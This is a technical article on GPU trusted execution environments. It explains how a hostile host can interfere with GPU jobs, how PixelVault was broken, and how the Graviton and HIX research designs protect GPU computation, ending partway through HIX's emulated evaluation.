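# GPU trusted execution from the first research prototypes to the Nvidia H100

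## How a host controls a GPU and what a GPU enclave must protect

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-protected place to run code. The operating system, the hypervisor (the software that divides a server into virtual machines) and the machine's owner cannot read or alter its contents. TEEs matter most in cloud computing, where a customer's data sits on a computer that someone else administers. Processor makers first built TEEs into CPUs. Graphics processing units (GPUs), which do much of the computation in machine learning, had none, so customers had to choose between the speed of a GPU and the secrecy of a TEE. Researchers published designs for a GPU TEE in 2018 and 2019. Nvidia later built one into a commercial GPU, the H100, which it announced in 2022.

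Those designs take for granted how a TEE works on a CPU and how a host computer drives a GPU.

### Trusted execution on the CPU

In 2018 the usual example was Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX). SGX creates an enclave, a TEE that protects one process or part of one. The enclave's code and data live in a reserved region of main memory, and the processor blocks all software outside the enclave from reaching them. The untrusted operating system still manages the enclave's page tables, which translate the virtual addresses a program uses into physical addresses in the memory chips. It could therefore swap one page for another, so the processor keeps its own record of which page belongs at which address. The hardware checks translations against this record (Jang, Tang and colleagues, 2019, *Heterogeneous Isolated Execution for Commodity GPUs*). An encryption engine encrypts data that leaves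 the processor chip for main memory and detects tampering.

A distant user still needs proof that the enclave is genuine, which remote attestation provides. *Graviton* (Volos, Vaswani and Bruno, 2018), one of the first GPU TEE designs, summarises the steps. The enclave requests a report containing a digest of its initial state, called a measurement. The processor signs the report with a key specific to that chip. The user checks the signature through an Intel service and compares the measurement with the expected value. The user agrees on an encryption key with the enclave and sends it secrets only after both checks succeed. The scheme depends on a root of trust, a component with a secret key that the manufacturer fixed in the hardware.

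The trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware, firmware and software that must behave correctly for the protection to hold. Wang and Oswald (2024) note in *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* that a smaller TCB usually has fewer places for a flaw, but they warn against ranking two designs by TCB size alone.

SGX requires the developer to split an application into a trusted part and an untrusted part, which is awkward for large programs. A confidential virtual machine (CVM), as provided by AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX, avoids the split by protecting a whole virtual machine. The application can run largely unchanged, but the TCB then includes a guest operating system.

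### One GPU job, and where a hostile host can interfere

Volos and colleagues use the example of a program that multiplies two matrices on an Nvidia GPU. The GPU sits on its own card with its own memory and connects to the host over a bus called PCIe.

The program's first call creates a context, which consists of an address space on the GPU and at least one channel, a queue for commands. The GPU driver does this work. This host software allocates GPU memory and submits work to the GPU, and it normally runs inside the operating system. The driver writes the context's page tables into GPU memory by memory-mapped input/output (MMIO), which lets the CPU reach a device's registers and memory as if they were ordinary addresses. Whoever controls the operating system also controls this path and can read GPU memory through it. Jang and colleagues list subtler attacks. An attacker can alter the CPU's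 page tables so that writes meant for the GPU go to the attacker's own memory, or reprogram the registers that route traffic across PCIe. An attacker can also present a GPU emulated in software, so that the victim shares encryption keys with it.

Next the program requests GPU memory for the two inputs and the product. The driver picks free physical pages and enters them in the context's page tables. The hardware of the time did not stop a compromised driver from entering the same pages in the tables of a second context that belonged to the attacker. The GPU would then translate the attacker's addresses to those pages, letting the attacker read the victim's matrices. Volos and colleagues call this page aliasing and judge it hard to prevent without new hardware.

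The matrices now have to cross the bus. The runtime, a library the program uses, places them in a buffer in host memory and queues a command for the GPU's copy engine. The engine fetches the data by direct memory access (DMA), without the CPU's help. While the data is in the buffer, the operating system can read or change it. The operating system can also redirect the transfer to different pages by editing the tables of the IOMMU, a unit that translates addresses for devices. An IOMMU can protect the host from a rogue device, but it can't protect the device's user from the host, because the operating system configures it. An attacker with physical access can also tap the PCIe bus.

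To start the multiplication, the runtime writes a group of commands into a command buffer, records their size and position in a second buffer, and updates a GPU register over MMIO. The update signals the GPU's command processor, which fetches commands from the host and passes them to the compute and copy engines. The launch command identifies the kernel, meaning the program that the GPU's cores run, not the operating system's kernel. It contains the address of the kernel's code, the entry point, the layout of threads and the parameters. A hostile operating system can change any of these before they reach the GPU. Changing the code address makes the GPU run the attacker's kernel on the victim's data, while changing a parameter makes the correct kernel work on the wrong data. The attacker can also leave the command unchanged and overwrite the kernel's code in GPU memory.

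The product comes back by DMA through the same kind of exposed buffer, and the program frees its GPU memory. Jang and colleagues note that GPUs typically reuse freed blocks without clearing them, so the next program can read the leftover data. Splitting the GPU among virtual machines fixes none of these weaknesses, because the hypervisor assigns each virtual machine its share of the device.

Volos and colleagues proposed that a GPU TEE should prevent anyone outside it from observing or altering the code, data and commands that pass between a trusted application and the GPU, or interfering with the computation. They excluded denial of service, as well as side channels, which leak information through such things as timing and memory access patterns.

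Moving the program into an SGX enclave does not protect the data it sends to the GPU. DMA cannot access SGX-protected memory, so the enclave has to copy its matrices to an ordinary buffer. Encrypting them first does not solve the problem, because the GPU then needs a key and code to decrypt them, and the driver can read the key and rewrite the code. A CVM can hold the driver as well as the program, but the host can still reach an ordinary GPU's registers and memory over PCIe. Among the first designs, Graviton puts the GPU's command processor in charge of the page tables, while HIX, by Jang and colleagues, moves the driver into an enclave and guards its path to the GPU.

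### The cost of CPU methods on a GPU

The obvious course was to copy SGX's memory protection onto the GPU. SGX encrypts each block of memory with the help of a counter. If *P* is the plain data, *a* the block's address and *n* its counter, the stored data is

*C* = *P* ⊕ AES<sub>*K*</sub>(*a*, *n*),

where *K* is a secret key, AES is a standard cipher and ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit. The counter goes up at every write, so the cipher never produces the same mask twice for one block. The mask does not depend on the data, so the processor can compute it while the data is still on its way from memory.

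Encryption alone does not reveal tampering, so the processor also stores a message authentication code (MAC), a short keyed checksum, with the data. An attacker could still restore an old block with its old MAC and counter. An integrity tree, or Merkle tree, detects this. In SGX's version, as *SecScale* (2024) describes it, the leaves hold the blocks' counters, each higher node holds counters for the nodes below it, and the root stays inside the TCB, where the attacker cannot rewrite it. Protecting more memory requires more counters and a deeper tree, which slows the checks. SGX's counters alone, at 56 bits for every 64-byte block, add 11% to storage and bandwidth, according to *MGX* (2020).

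A CPU can tolerate memory encryption because its encryption engine is about as fast as its memory bus, but GPU memory is much faster. *SEALing Neural Network Models in Secure Deep Learning Accelerators* (2020) describes a simulated GPU with one encryption engine in each of its six memory controllers. Together, the engines handled 48 GB/s, far less than the memory could deliver, and the GPU completed 45 to 54% fewer instructions per cycle on matrix multiplication.

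Memory protection slows a GPU even with faster encryption engines. Yuan, Yudha and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Secure Memory Architecture for GPUs*, simulated a GPU based on Nvidia's Volta generation, with 868 GB/s of memory bandwidth and enough encryption engines to match it. Turning on counters, MACs and an integrity tree reduced instructions per cycle by 65.9% on average across 14 benchmarks, and by 91% on the worst. Setting the time for all cryptography to zero did not help, but perfect caches for the counters, MACs and tree nodes brought the GPU close to its normal speed. The bottleneck was therefore fetching this extra data, which competes with ordinary data for the memory bus. The extra data also occupied 290 MB for every 4 GB protected, about 7%.

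Some of that loss came from copying the CPU design too closely. In *PSSM*, Yuan, Solihin and Zhou (2021) gave each partition of the GPU's memory its own counters and tree, and rearranged the stored information to suit the GPU's caches. In their simulations, this cut the average slowdown from 59% to 17%, and from 30% to 5% for encryption without integrity checks. The first GPU TEE designs, from three years earlier, could not use these changes.

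SGX's checks on address translation also suit GPUs poorly. A GPU runs thousands of threads that share translation hardware, so a delay there can stall many of them. Volos and colleagues expected SGX-style checks to leave a GPU severely under-used, but they based this on earlier research and did not measure it.

They avoided the overhead of memory encryption by trusting the memory. Server GPUs had begun to use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits in the same package as the GPU chip and connects to it through silicon. Tapping that connection is far harder than tapping the copper traces between a CPU and its memory, even for someone with physical access to the card. *PSSM* objects that many commercial GPUs still used separate GDDR memory chips, which an attacker can easily get at. It adds that even stacked memory such as HBM may be open to rowhammer, an attack that flips bits by repeatedly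 accessing neighbouring rows of memory. Trusting the memory is reasonable for a card with HBM but hard to justify for one with GDDR.

### PixelVault and its failure

*PixelVault* (Vasiliadis, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, 2014) predates all of these designs and used an unmodified GPU. It was designed to keep a server's cryptographic keys secret even if an attacker took complete control of the host. Earlier that year, the Heartbleed bug had let attackers read private keys from web servers' memory. PixelVault kept the keys on an Nvidia GTX 480 and did all the cryptography there.

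The PixelVault researchers first examined what one kernel can recover from an earlier one. Even other processes could read data in the GPU's main memory. Later kernels in the same context could read data left in fast on-chip shared memory. But when a later kernel read the registers, the small stores that feed the arithmetic units, it always found zeros. PixelVault therefore kept a master key only in registers and used it to encrypt a larger store of keys in main memory. To use one of those keys, the GPU decrypted it inside the registers.

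The code needed protection too. It was small enough (6.9 KB for RSA and 7.5 KB for AES) to fit in the GPU's instruction cache, so PixelVault could erase the copy in main memory once the cache was full. The kernel then ran indefinitely. GPUs of that generation could not pause a kernel and resume it later, so an attacker could supposedly only kill it, which would also destroy the master key. The administrator had to load the key early in a trusted boot, before the machine went online. With 8,192 messages at a time, PixelVault performed about 24,900 RSA decryptions a second, compared with 1,633 on the CPU, but with a single message at a time it performed only 15 a second.

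Much of this rested on assumptions about behaviour that Nvidia had never documented. *Understanding The Security of Discrete GPUs* (Zhu, Kim and colleagues, 2017) tested these assumptions on two Nvidia Tesla cards and found three of them false.

PixelVault assumes that nobody can replace code already in the instruction cache. Zhu and colleagues found MMIO registers that flush this cache. While a kernel was adding matrices, they overwrote its add instructions in GPU memory with subtract instructions and flushed the cache, and the kernel began to subtract. Locating the code took 3.1 seconds, which is fast enough when the target kernel runs indefinitely. Code that PixelVault has erased from GPU memory would be harder to locate, but an attacker could try each possible address.

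A simpler attack used Nvidia's debugger. Vasiliadis and colleagues had attached it to PixelVault with full administrator rights under version 4.2 of CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and failed to read the on-chip memory. From version 5.0, the debugger could attach to any running kernel, and Zhu and colleagues used it to read an AES key from the registers of a program they had written to imitate PixelVault.

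They also recovered the registers of a kernel that had ended, if a second kernel from the same process was still running. Of the three attacks, this one is the least certain to work against PixelVault itself, because PixelVault filled the GPU with idle threads to keep a second kernel out. Any one of the three would have been enough to expose the master key. Volos and colleagues add that the design was weakened because GPUs did not clear memory pages on allocation and did not isolate kernels from one another.

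Zhu and colleagues concluded that GPUs could not serve as secure coprocessors or be part of a system's TCB. A manufacturer that keeps its architecture secret can change it at any time, and an apparent hardware limit may turn out to be only a missing software feature, as the debugger showed. PixelVault could have corrupted the debugger's entry points in its own copy of Nvidia's library, but it could not disable the hardware's ability to stop a running kernel.

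## Graviton, 2018: enclaves enforced by the GPU's command processor

Stavros Volos and Kapil Vaswani of Microsoft Research and Rodrigo Bruno of the University of Lisbon presented Graviton in October 2018. *SoK* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 51 TEE designs for GPUs and other accelerators, dates the formal study of the field to Graviton. Microsoft says the project informed Nvidia's later confidential computing features.

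Under Graviton, the GPU driver still chooses where to put data in GPU memory, but it can no longer write the page tables itself. It has to send each change as a command to the GPU's command processor, which carries it out only if doing so would not expose anyone else's data. Volos and colleagues change only the command processor and the unit that connects the GPU to PCIe, leaving the cores, the address-translation hardware and the memory controller as they are.

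### Threat model

The attacker controls the drivers, the operating system and the hypervisor, and can run their own kernels on the GPU alongside the victim's. They also have physical access to the server, so they can tap the PCIe bus and the bus between the CPU and its memory.

The TCB contains the GPU package with its firmware and memory, the CPU package with its TEE, and the user's application and GPU runtime. The application and runtime run inside a CPU enclave or on a machine on the user's premises.

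Volos and colleagues exclude denial of service, side channels and attacks during manufacture from their threat model. One such manufacturing attack would be a packaging firm placing a malicious chip between the GPU and its memory. Excluding side channels matters because Graviton lets users who distrust each other share a GPU at the same time. Hunt, Jia and colleagues object in *Isolation and Beyond* (2019) that trusting the memory does not prevent leaks through shared caches and arithmetic units.

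Volos and colleagues trust the GPU's memory because an attacker would have difficulty tapping it inside the package. This keeps the hardware changes small, since the memory controller needs no encryption or integrity tree. Wang and colleagues, however, count the lack of memory encryption in many accelerator TEEs as a failure to defend against physical attack.

Later evidence supports the assumption for HBM better than for GDDR. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) used rowhammer to flip bits in the GDDR6 memory of four Nvidia workstation cards. On one card, they corrupted the GPU's page tables and took control of the host, even with error correction turned on. Such a flip would also defeat Graviton, because the command processor checks commands and would not detect a later change to a stored page-table entry. The attack flipped no bits on the HBM cards they tried, though this does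 not prove that HBM is immune.

Nvidia has since made the same choice. According to *CloakLM* (2026), Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs control access to HBM but leave its contents unencrypted, because encryption would slow every memory access. The RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition uses memory outside the package, and Nvidia (2025) says it encrypts the traffic between that memory and the GPU.

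### Keys and attestation

The manufacturer burns a secret endorsement key into fuses on each GPU. This key is the root of trust and never leaves the package. At every boot the GPU generates a new pair of attestation keys, keeps the private one in the command processor and signs the public one with the endorsement key. The driver forwards the signed key to a certificate authority, which checks the signature against the manufacturer's list of public endorsement keys and issues a certificate. The driver can safely carry these messages because it cannot forge the signatures.

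Graviton's version of an enclave is the secure context, a set of GPU memory, command queues and registers tied to one user's key pair. Each secure context has one or more secure channels. To open a channel, the user's runtime gives the user's public key to the driver, which passes it to the GPU in a CH_CREATE command. The command processor generates a channel encryption key (CEK) and encrypts it with that public key, so only the runtime can recover it.

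The GPU returns the encrypted CEK in a quote, a short report signed with its attestation key. The quote also contains a hash of the user's public key, the channel's identifier, the firmware version, and flags that show whether debugging and preemption (interrupting a running kernel) are on. The runtime checks the certificate, the signature and the hash. A GPU emulated in software fails because it has no valid certificate. If the driver substitutes its own public key to learn the CEK, the hash does not match.

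From then on the runtime encrypts every command it sends through the channel. It uses AES-GCM, which also reveals tampering, and a counter that changes with each command. The counter lets the command processor detect commands the host has dropped, repeated or reordered. The operating system can no longer change a kernel's address or parameters on the way to the GPU.

### Memory regions and page ownership

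Graviton divides GPU memory into three regions:

| Region | Who can reach it | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | The host, over PCIe, and the GPU's engines | Buffers for synchronisation and interrupts |
| Protected | The GPU's engines | Users' code and data, page tables |
| Hidden | The command processor | CEKs, counters and the page-ownership table |

The PCIe controller enforces the boundaries by checking each incoming address against the regions' limits. Untrusted host software sets the size of each region at start-up. A malicious administrator could make the protected region too small for anyone to create a secure context, which would deny service but not expose data.

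For a physical page *P* that holds sensitive contents of a secure context *C*, the hardware has to maintain four invariants:

1. No channel of another context can map *P*.
2. Nobody can unmap *P* without authorisation from the user who holds the CEK.
3. Untrusted software on the host cannot reach *P* over MMIO.
4. *P* is blank before a channel of another context maps it.

Sensitive contents include the user's code and data, and the page tables of every channel on the GPU, secure or not. If the page tables of ordinary channels were not included, the driver could edit them to point at a victim's page.

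The region boundaries enforce the third invariant. To enforce the first two, the command processor keeps a page-ownership table called the Protected Memory Metadata. Each 4 KB page has an entry that records which channel owns the page, whether the page is free or mapped, and how many channels map it. A lock bit marks pages that can't be unmapped without the user's permission. Another field records which page table contains the mapping, so the command processor can find a physical page's virtual address. For pages that hold page tables, the entry also counts the mappings in use.

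Each entry takes 8 bytes. For a GPU with 6 GB of memory, the whole table takes

(6 × 2³⁰ bytes ÷ 2¹² bytes per page) × 8 bytes = 1,572,864 × 8 bytes = 12 MB,

or about 0.2% of the memory. The counters, MACs and integrity tree that Yuan and colleagues simulated took about 7%.

### Setting up a matrix multiplication

Suppose a program multiplies matrices *A* and *B* to give *C*, and all three have 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns of four-byte numbers. Each matrix then takes 4 MB, or 1,024 small pages.

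The driver has to configure the program's channel without knowing its CEK, so it uses a separate bootstrap channel, which it sets up over MMIO in the unprotected region. Since the driver controls the bootstrap channel's page tables, it could point them at anyone's memory. The command processor therefore bars bootstrap channels from the copy and compute engines and accepts only commands from them that configure other channels.

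**CH_CREATE** opens the program's channel. The driver supplies pages for the channel descriptor, which identifies the channel's address space, and for the page directory, the top level of the channel's page tables. The command processor checks that these pages are free and lie in the protected region. It then records the new owner, locks the pages and wipes the page directory so that the driver cannot leave old address translations in it.

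**CH_PDE** adds a page table to the directory. The command processor makes the same checks, then locks and wipes the page table. It also accepts a page table that another channel already uses, provided both channels belong to the same context. Programs need this sharing to run several streams of work over the same data.

**CH_PTE** maps the matrices. For *A*, the driver chooses a range of virtual addresses and 1,024 free physical pages. The command processor checks each page against the ownership table and writes the mappings. It also clears old translations from the GPU's translation cache, which the driver normally does.

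The runtime still has to confirm where the driver put *A*, because a secure channel may also map unprotected pages for purposes such as synchronisation. CH_PTE therefore returns a summary containing the channel, the starting address, the number of pages mapped, how many of them are protected, and a hash of the protected pages' physical addresses. The command processor authenticates the summary with a MAC under the CEK. If the driver put any part of *A* in the unprotected region, the count of protected pages would be less than 1,024, and the runtime would detect this before sending any data.

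### A malicious driver tries to remap a page

Suppose the program owns channel 7 and physical page 5,000 contains part of *A*. A malicious driver opens channel 9 with its own key pair, then issues CH_PTE to map page 5,000 into channel 9. This is the page aliasing attack that worked on ordinary GPUs.

The command processor looks up page 5,000 and finds that channel 7 has already mapped it. It compares the hashes of the two channels' public keys. The hashes differ, so the command fails, and the command processor writes an error code to a register for the driver to read.

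The driver cannot free the page first, because the page is locked. CH_PTE will unmap a locked page only if given a MAC over the channel, the virtual address and the size, computed with the victim's CEK, which the driver does not have. Replaying a MAC from an earlier request also fails, because the channel's counter has since advanced.

If the driver opened channel 9 with the victim's public key, it would pass the hash comparison, because both channels would then belong to the same context. But the channels would also share a CEK that the driver could not decrypt, so it could not send channel 9 a command to read anything.

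The driver can always destroy channel 7. CH_DESTROY normally requires a MAC from the user, but the command processor also accepts it without one, because otherwise a crashed program would tie up its memory forever. When there is no MAC, the command processor wipes the pages that only this channel had mapped and flushes the caches before releasing the pages. An attacker who controls the driver can therefore end the victim's computation but gets only blank pages.

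### Moving the data and running the kernel

The matrices still have to cross the PCIe bus. Graviton encrypts them in the CPU enclave and decrypts them with AuthDec, an ordinary kernel that runs on the GPU's cores.

AuthDec arrives over the untrusted bus as unencrypted code, so the runtime must first check that nobody has altered it. The runtime issues **CH_MEASURE**, which makes the command processor compute a digest of the pages that hold AuthDec and authenticate the digest with the CEK. The runtime compares this digest with one it computed inside the enclave, and gives AuthDec a key only if the two match.

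To send *A*, the runtime encrypts it under a fresh key and puts the result in an ordinary buffer in host memory. An encrypted command makes the copy engine move the buffer's contents into the protected region. A second encrypted command launches AuthDec with the data's address, the key and the expected authentication tag, which is a value computed from the data and used to detect any change. AuthDec recomputes the tag and, if it matches, decrypts *A* in place.

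The runtime sends *B* the same way, followed by the code and constants of the multiplication kernel. It then launches the multiplication with another encrypted command. The GPU returns the product encrypted, and the runtime decrypts it in the enclave.

To free *A*, the runtime runs a small kernel that overwrites its pages, then gives the driver a MAC that authorises unmapping them. The driver passes the MAC to the GPU in another CH_PTE command. When the program finishes, CH_DESTROY closes the channel.

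Decrypting in software means that a user can change the cipher without new hardware, but it makes copying slow. Volos and colleagues timed each stage, using AES with 256-bit keys for encryption and a variant of the SHA-3 hash function to detect tampering:

| Stage (milliseconds) | 4 KB | 4 MB | 64 MB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary copy | 0.02 | 1.07 | 11.05 |
| AES on the CPU | 0.01 | 1.46 | 25.45 |
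| SHA-3 on the CPU | 0.02 | 3.19 | 51.79 |
| SHA-3 on the GPU | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| AES on the GPU | 0.31 | 6.54 | 87.98 |
| Total | 0.46 | 12.57 | 176.87 |

A 4 MB matrix takes about 12 times as long to send as it would without protection, and a 64 MB matrix takes 16 times as long. Hashing on the CPU and AES on the GPU take up most of that time. Volos and colleagues say both are slow because the CPU had no instructions for SHA-3 and the GPU had none for AES.

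### Tests on emulated hardware

No GPU with Graviton's extensions existed, and outsiders could not reprogram the command processors of commercial cards. Volos and colleagues therefore emulated the new commands on two Nvidia gaming cards, the GTX 780 and the GTX Titan Black. They used nouveau, an open-source driver, with open-source versions of Nvidia's CUDA libraries. The researchers reported results only for the Titan Black because the two cards showed similar trends.

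The emulator broke each new command into 32-bit values. For each value, it sent the GPU a short series of existing commands that wrote the value to a register and raised an interrupt on the host. The host's interrupt handler read each value from the register and reassembled the command. It then made the ownership checks and updated the page tables over MMIO.

The checks therefore ran in the host's kernel, which Graviton's threat model treats as hostile. The application and runtime also ran outside an SGX enclave, because Volos and colleagues left that port out of scope. The prototype's cards, the GeForce GTX TITAN Black and GTX 780, used GDDR5, according to Nvidia's product pages, and the threat model does not trust that kind of memory. The prototype could be used to estimate how much Graviton would slow programs down, but not to show that its protection would hold against an attacker.

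The emulation makes commands look slower than they would be, because every lookup in the ownership table crossed the PCIe bus, whereas a real command processor would read the table from the GPU's own memory. But leaving out SGX makes the whole system look faster. Hunt and colleagues noted in 2019 that SGX enclaves could use only 128 MB of physical memory per CPU, which would be tight for a program preparing large batches of data.

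Under emulation, creating a channel took about 2.3 milliseconds, nearly all of it spent wiping the page directory. Destroying one took 10.7 milliseconds, mainly because the emulator walked the directory and updated the ownership table. Checking ownership took 14 microseconds for eight small pages and 297 microseconds for eight big pages. Each big page is 128 KB and the table tracks memory in 4 KB units, so eight big pages have 256 entries to check.

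Some of this overhead occurs only once per program. Creating a context took 253 milliseconds instead of 78, with most of the time spent generating the user's RSA key pair. Loading a program's kernels rose from 1.7 to 85 milliseconds because the runtime had to measure the decryption code and send the kernels by secure copy. Memory allocation rose from 0.02 to 0.19 milliseconds for small pages, which could matter for a program that allocates many short-lived objects. Volos and colleagues attributed most of that increase to the emulation.

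The Graviton paper's most detailed test trained an 11-layer neural network on Cifar-10, a set of 60,000 small images in ten classes. The network reached the same accuracy with and without Graviton. Under full emulation, start-up was 73% slower, testing 57% slower and training 53% slower.

Most of the slowdown in testing and training came from authenticating commands. The network launches many short kernels, each needing its own encrypted command, and every secure launch had a latency of 9.2 microseconds, including 3 microseconds for decryption in the emulator. A decryption engine built into the command processor would be much faster, so Volos and colleagues also modelled one. To do this, they had the emulator send commands to the GPU unencrypted and add a delay of about 30 nanoseconds, based on the published speed of a commercial AES circuit. With the modelled engine, authenticating commands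 slowed testing and training by 5–7%, compared with 35–41% under full emulation, and the total slowdown on Cifar-10 fell to 17%.

This 17% is the lower end of the 17 to 33% range in the paper's abstract, and it assumes a hardware decryption engine that did not exist. The results for the three benchmarks were:

| Benchmark | Slowdown | Main causes |
|---|---|---|
| Cifar-10, image classification | 17% | Secure copying and command authentication |
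| BlackScholes, pricing of financial options | 26% | Creating the secure context and loading the kernels |
| MNIST, a network that compresses images of digits | 33% | Secure copying |

BlackScholes runs one long kernel per batch, so it sends few commands and a decryption engine would hardly help it. The MNIST figure appears in the same chart as the 17% for Cifar-10 and probably assumes the same engine. MNIST has a higher overhead than Cifar-10 because its layers do less computation, so copying is a larger share of the total. In their conference talk, Volos and colleagues said the overhead depends on the ratio of computation to data transfer. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to the overhead of a program with a different ratio.

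Volos and colleagues also describe the hardware changes as simple. In support, they list the parts that would change: new commands and an AES engine in the command processor, address checks in the PCIe controller, and a security module for the endorsement key. They do not estimate the chip area or design work involved.

### Problems left open

Graviton protects work on a single GPU. Large machine learning jobs run on many GPUs that constantly exchange data, but Volos and colleagues left secure communication between GPUs to future work.

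Some GPU programs use more memory than the card has, so the driver uses on-demand paging to move pages in from the host when a kernel needs them. Graviton has no secure way to do this, because the driver cannot read a protected page to move it out and needs the user's authorisation to unmap one.

As programs allocate and free memory, the free pages become scattered. A driver normally compacts memory by moving data together, but Graviton's driver cannot access protected pages. Free memory can then become too fragmented to use well, particularly for 128 KB pages, which need an unbroken stretch of memory. Volos and colleagues suggested that future hardware could do the compaction.

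**Dependence on a CPU enclave.** In the cloud, Graviton needs a CPU TEE to hold the CEK and the unencrypted data. An attacker who breaks into the CPU enclave can take the CEK and send commands to the GPU as if they were the user. Volos and colleagues wanted to find out whether they could remove this dependence and how much that would slow the system. Vaswani and Volos later worked with the chipmaker Graphcore on *Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator* (2023), a design that Wang and colleagues list as working with or without a CPU TEE.

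## HIX, 2019: protection built into the CPU and the PCIe bus

In April 2019, a group at KAIST in South Korea and Columbia University in New York presented HIX, short for Heterogeneous Isolated Execution. HIX changes the CPU and its link to the PCIe bus and leaves the GPU unmodified. The group developed it while Microsoft's researchers were working on Graviton, which changes the GPU's command processor instead of the CPU.

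All software on the host reaches the GPU through the CPU, so Jang and colleagues concluded that the CPU could block every program except a trusted GPU driver, which they put in an enclave. Since the GPU needs no changes, they suggested giving solid-state drives and other accelerators their own enclaves.

An earlier design, SGXIO, used a trusted hypervisor to guard the path between an enclave and a device. Jang and colleagues objected that it relies on virtualising the device, which slows GPUs considerably.

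### Threat model

The attacker controls the operating system, the hypervisor and every driver outside an enclave. They can read ordinary main memory and change the system address map, which determines whether an address leads to memory or to a device.

HIX's attacker, unlike Graviton's, has no physical access to the hardware. HIX trusts the CPU package and the whole GPU card, including its memory. The threat model also excludes side channels, denial of service and bugs in the user's own code.

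### The GPU enclave and its two tables

SGX does not control access to MMIO addresses, so putting the driver in an ordinary enclave would not stop the operating system from accessing GPU memory. HIX therefore adds a GPU enclave, which has exclusive access to one GPU's MMIO region. A small part of the driver stays in the operating system for harmless tasks such as assigning virtual addresses.

Two new processor instructions set up the GPU enclave.

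The **EGCREATE** instruction assigns the GPU to a GPU enclave. The driver supplies the GPU's number on the bus, such as 01:00.0. The processor confirms that a real device has this number and that no other GPU enclave owns it, then records the number and the enclave's identifier in the GPU enclave control structure (GECS).

**EGADD** registers the addresses. The driver supplies a virtual address to use and the physical MMIO address it should map to. The processor checks that the enclave and the GPU are allowed to use these addresses, then records the pair in the trusted GPU MMIO region (TGMR) table.

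Both tables sit in the part of memory that SGX reserves for itself, where no software can read or change them.

### Four checks on an address translation

A CPU keeps recent address translations in a small cache, the translation lookaside buffer (TLB). When a translation is missing, a hardware unit called the page table walker fetches it from the page tables, which the untrusted operating system controls. Under HIX, the walker makes four checks before it loads a translation for the GPU's MMIO region:

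1. The current process is the GPU enclave that GECS lists as the GPU's owner.
2. The virtual address is the one the GPU enclave requested.
3. The virtual address matches the record in TGMR.
4. The physical address matches the record in TGMR.

If any check fails, the processor denies the access.

Suppose the driver has registered virtual address 0x7000 for physical address 0x1000, where the GPU's command buffer begins. A malicious operating system could map 0x1000 into a process of its own, but that process would fail the first check. If the operating system instead edited the driver's page table so that 0x7000 led to ordinary memory, where it could collect the driver's commands, the fourth check would catch the change.

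The processor makes these checks only when it loads a translation into the TLB, so later accesses through that entry need none. SGX already checks enclave memory this way, and HIX can reuse part of that circuitry. HIX does not change the GPU's own translation hardware, where Volos and colleagues feared that such checks would stall thousands of threads.

### Freezing the route across PCIe

A command sent to the correct physical address still may not reach the GPU. PCIe devices form a tree, which the PCIe root complex connects to the CPU. When a program writes to an MMIO address, the root complex puts the write in a packet. Registers in the devices and switches along the way determine where the packet goes. The BIOS sets these registers at start-up, but privileged software can change them later.

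Jang and colleagues illustrate the danger with a GPU and an untrusted device on the same bus. The attacker swaps the address ranges in the two devices' registers. The driver's write to the GPU's old address still passes all four checks, but the packet now goes to the untrusted device.

HIX prevents this with MMIO lockdown, which begins when the driver calls EGCREATE. From then on, the root complex checks every write to a configuration register and discards any that would change the address map or the routing between itself and the GPU. A later security standard for PCIe devices also has a locked state.

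Lockdown alone would preserve any change an attacker had made before it. The processor therefore includes the registers' values in the GPU enclave's measurement, and the enclave checks the route during initialisation.

The lockdown also blocks one legitimate operation, finding out how much address space a device needs. Software does this by writing all ones to one of the device's address registers, and the root complex would discard that write. Jang and colleagues suggest allowing writes of this value.

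### Encrypted data with a single copy

The user's program runs in its own SGX enclave. This enclave and the GPU enclave first attest to each other. The two enclaves and the GPU then agree on a shared key by Diffie–Hellman key exchange, which keeps the key secret even if others can read the messages.

Suppose the program wants to send a matrix to the GPU:

1. The user enclave sends the GPU enclave an encrypted request that includes the size of the matrix.
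2. Once the GPU enclave accepts, the user enclave encrypts the matrix and writes it to ordinary memory that both enclaves can reach.
3. The GPU enclave commands the GPU to copy the encrypted matrix straight from there into GPU memory, usually by DMA.
4. The GPU enclave launches a kernel that decrypts the matrix on the GPU.

Results return the same way in reverse, with the GPU encrypting them before the copy.

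HIX shares one key among the user enclave, the GPU enclave and the GPU, which avoids an extra copy and an extra encryption. In a simpler design with a separate key for each link, the GPU enclave would have to copy the data in, decrypt it, encrypt it again under the other key and copy it out to the GPU. HIX also splits large transfers into chunks and encrypts the next chunk while the current one is being sent.

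The operating system can still redirect a DMA transfer by changing the IOMMU's tables, but it gets only encrypted data. If it substitutes data of its own, the authentication check fails. The cipher, OCB-AES with a 128-bit key, both encrypts and authenticates the data, and a counter that changes with each message prevents replays.

Commands take a different path, in which the GPU enclave decrypts the user's request and writes the resulting command to a buffer in the GPU's MMIO region. An unmodified GPU cannot decrypt commands, so HIX relies on the four checks and the lockdown to protect them.

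### If the operating system kills the GPU enclave

The operating system schedules the GPU enclave like any other process and can kill it at any time. If it does, the victim's data remains in GPU memory with no driver to protect it.

When the GPU enclave dies, HIX leaves its entries in GECS and TGMR. The processor still treats the dead enclave as the GPU's owner, so it blocks every other process from using the GPU, including a new GPU enclave. The GPU stays unusable until someone shuts the machine down and starts it again, which clears the GPU's memory and registers along with both tables.

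The operating system can also request that the GPU enclave stop. The enclave then aborts all GPU work, clears the data, notifies the user enclaves that the GPU is no longer trusted, and returns the GPU to the operating system.

If the GPU enclave crashes under HIX, no one can use the GPU until the machine restarts. A malicious operating system could cause this deliberately, though denial of service is outside the threat model. Graviton recovers from a crash more easily, because its command processor can wipe and release one user's pages while other users keep working.

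### Tests on an emulated machine

No processor had HIX's new instructions, so Jang and colleagues emulated them with KVM and QEMU, two programs for running virtual machines on Linux. Executing one of the instructions transferred control from the virtual machine to KVM, which kept the two tables and checked the addresses. QEMU emulated a PCIe root port that enforced the lockdown.

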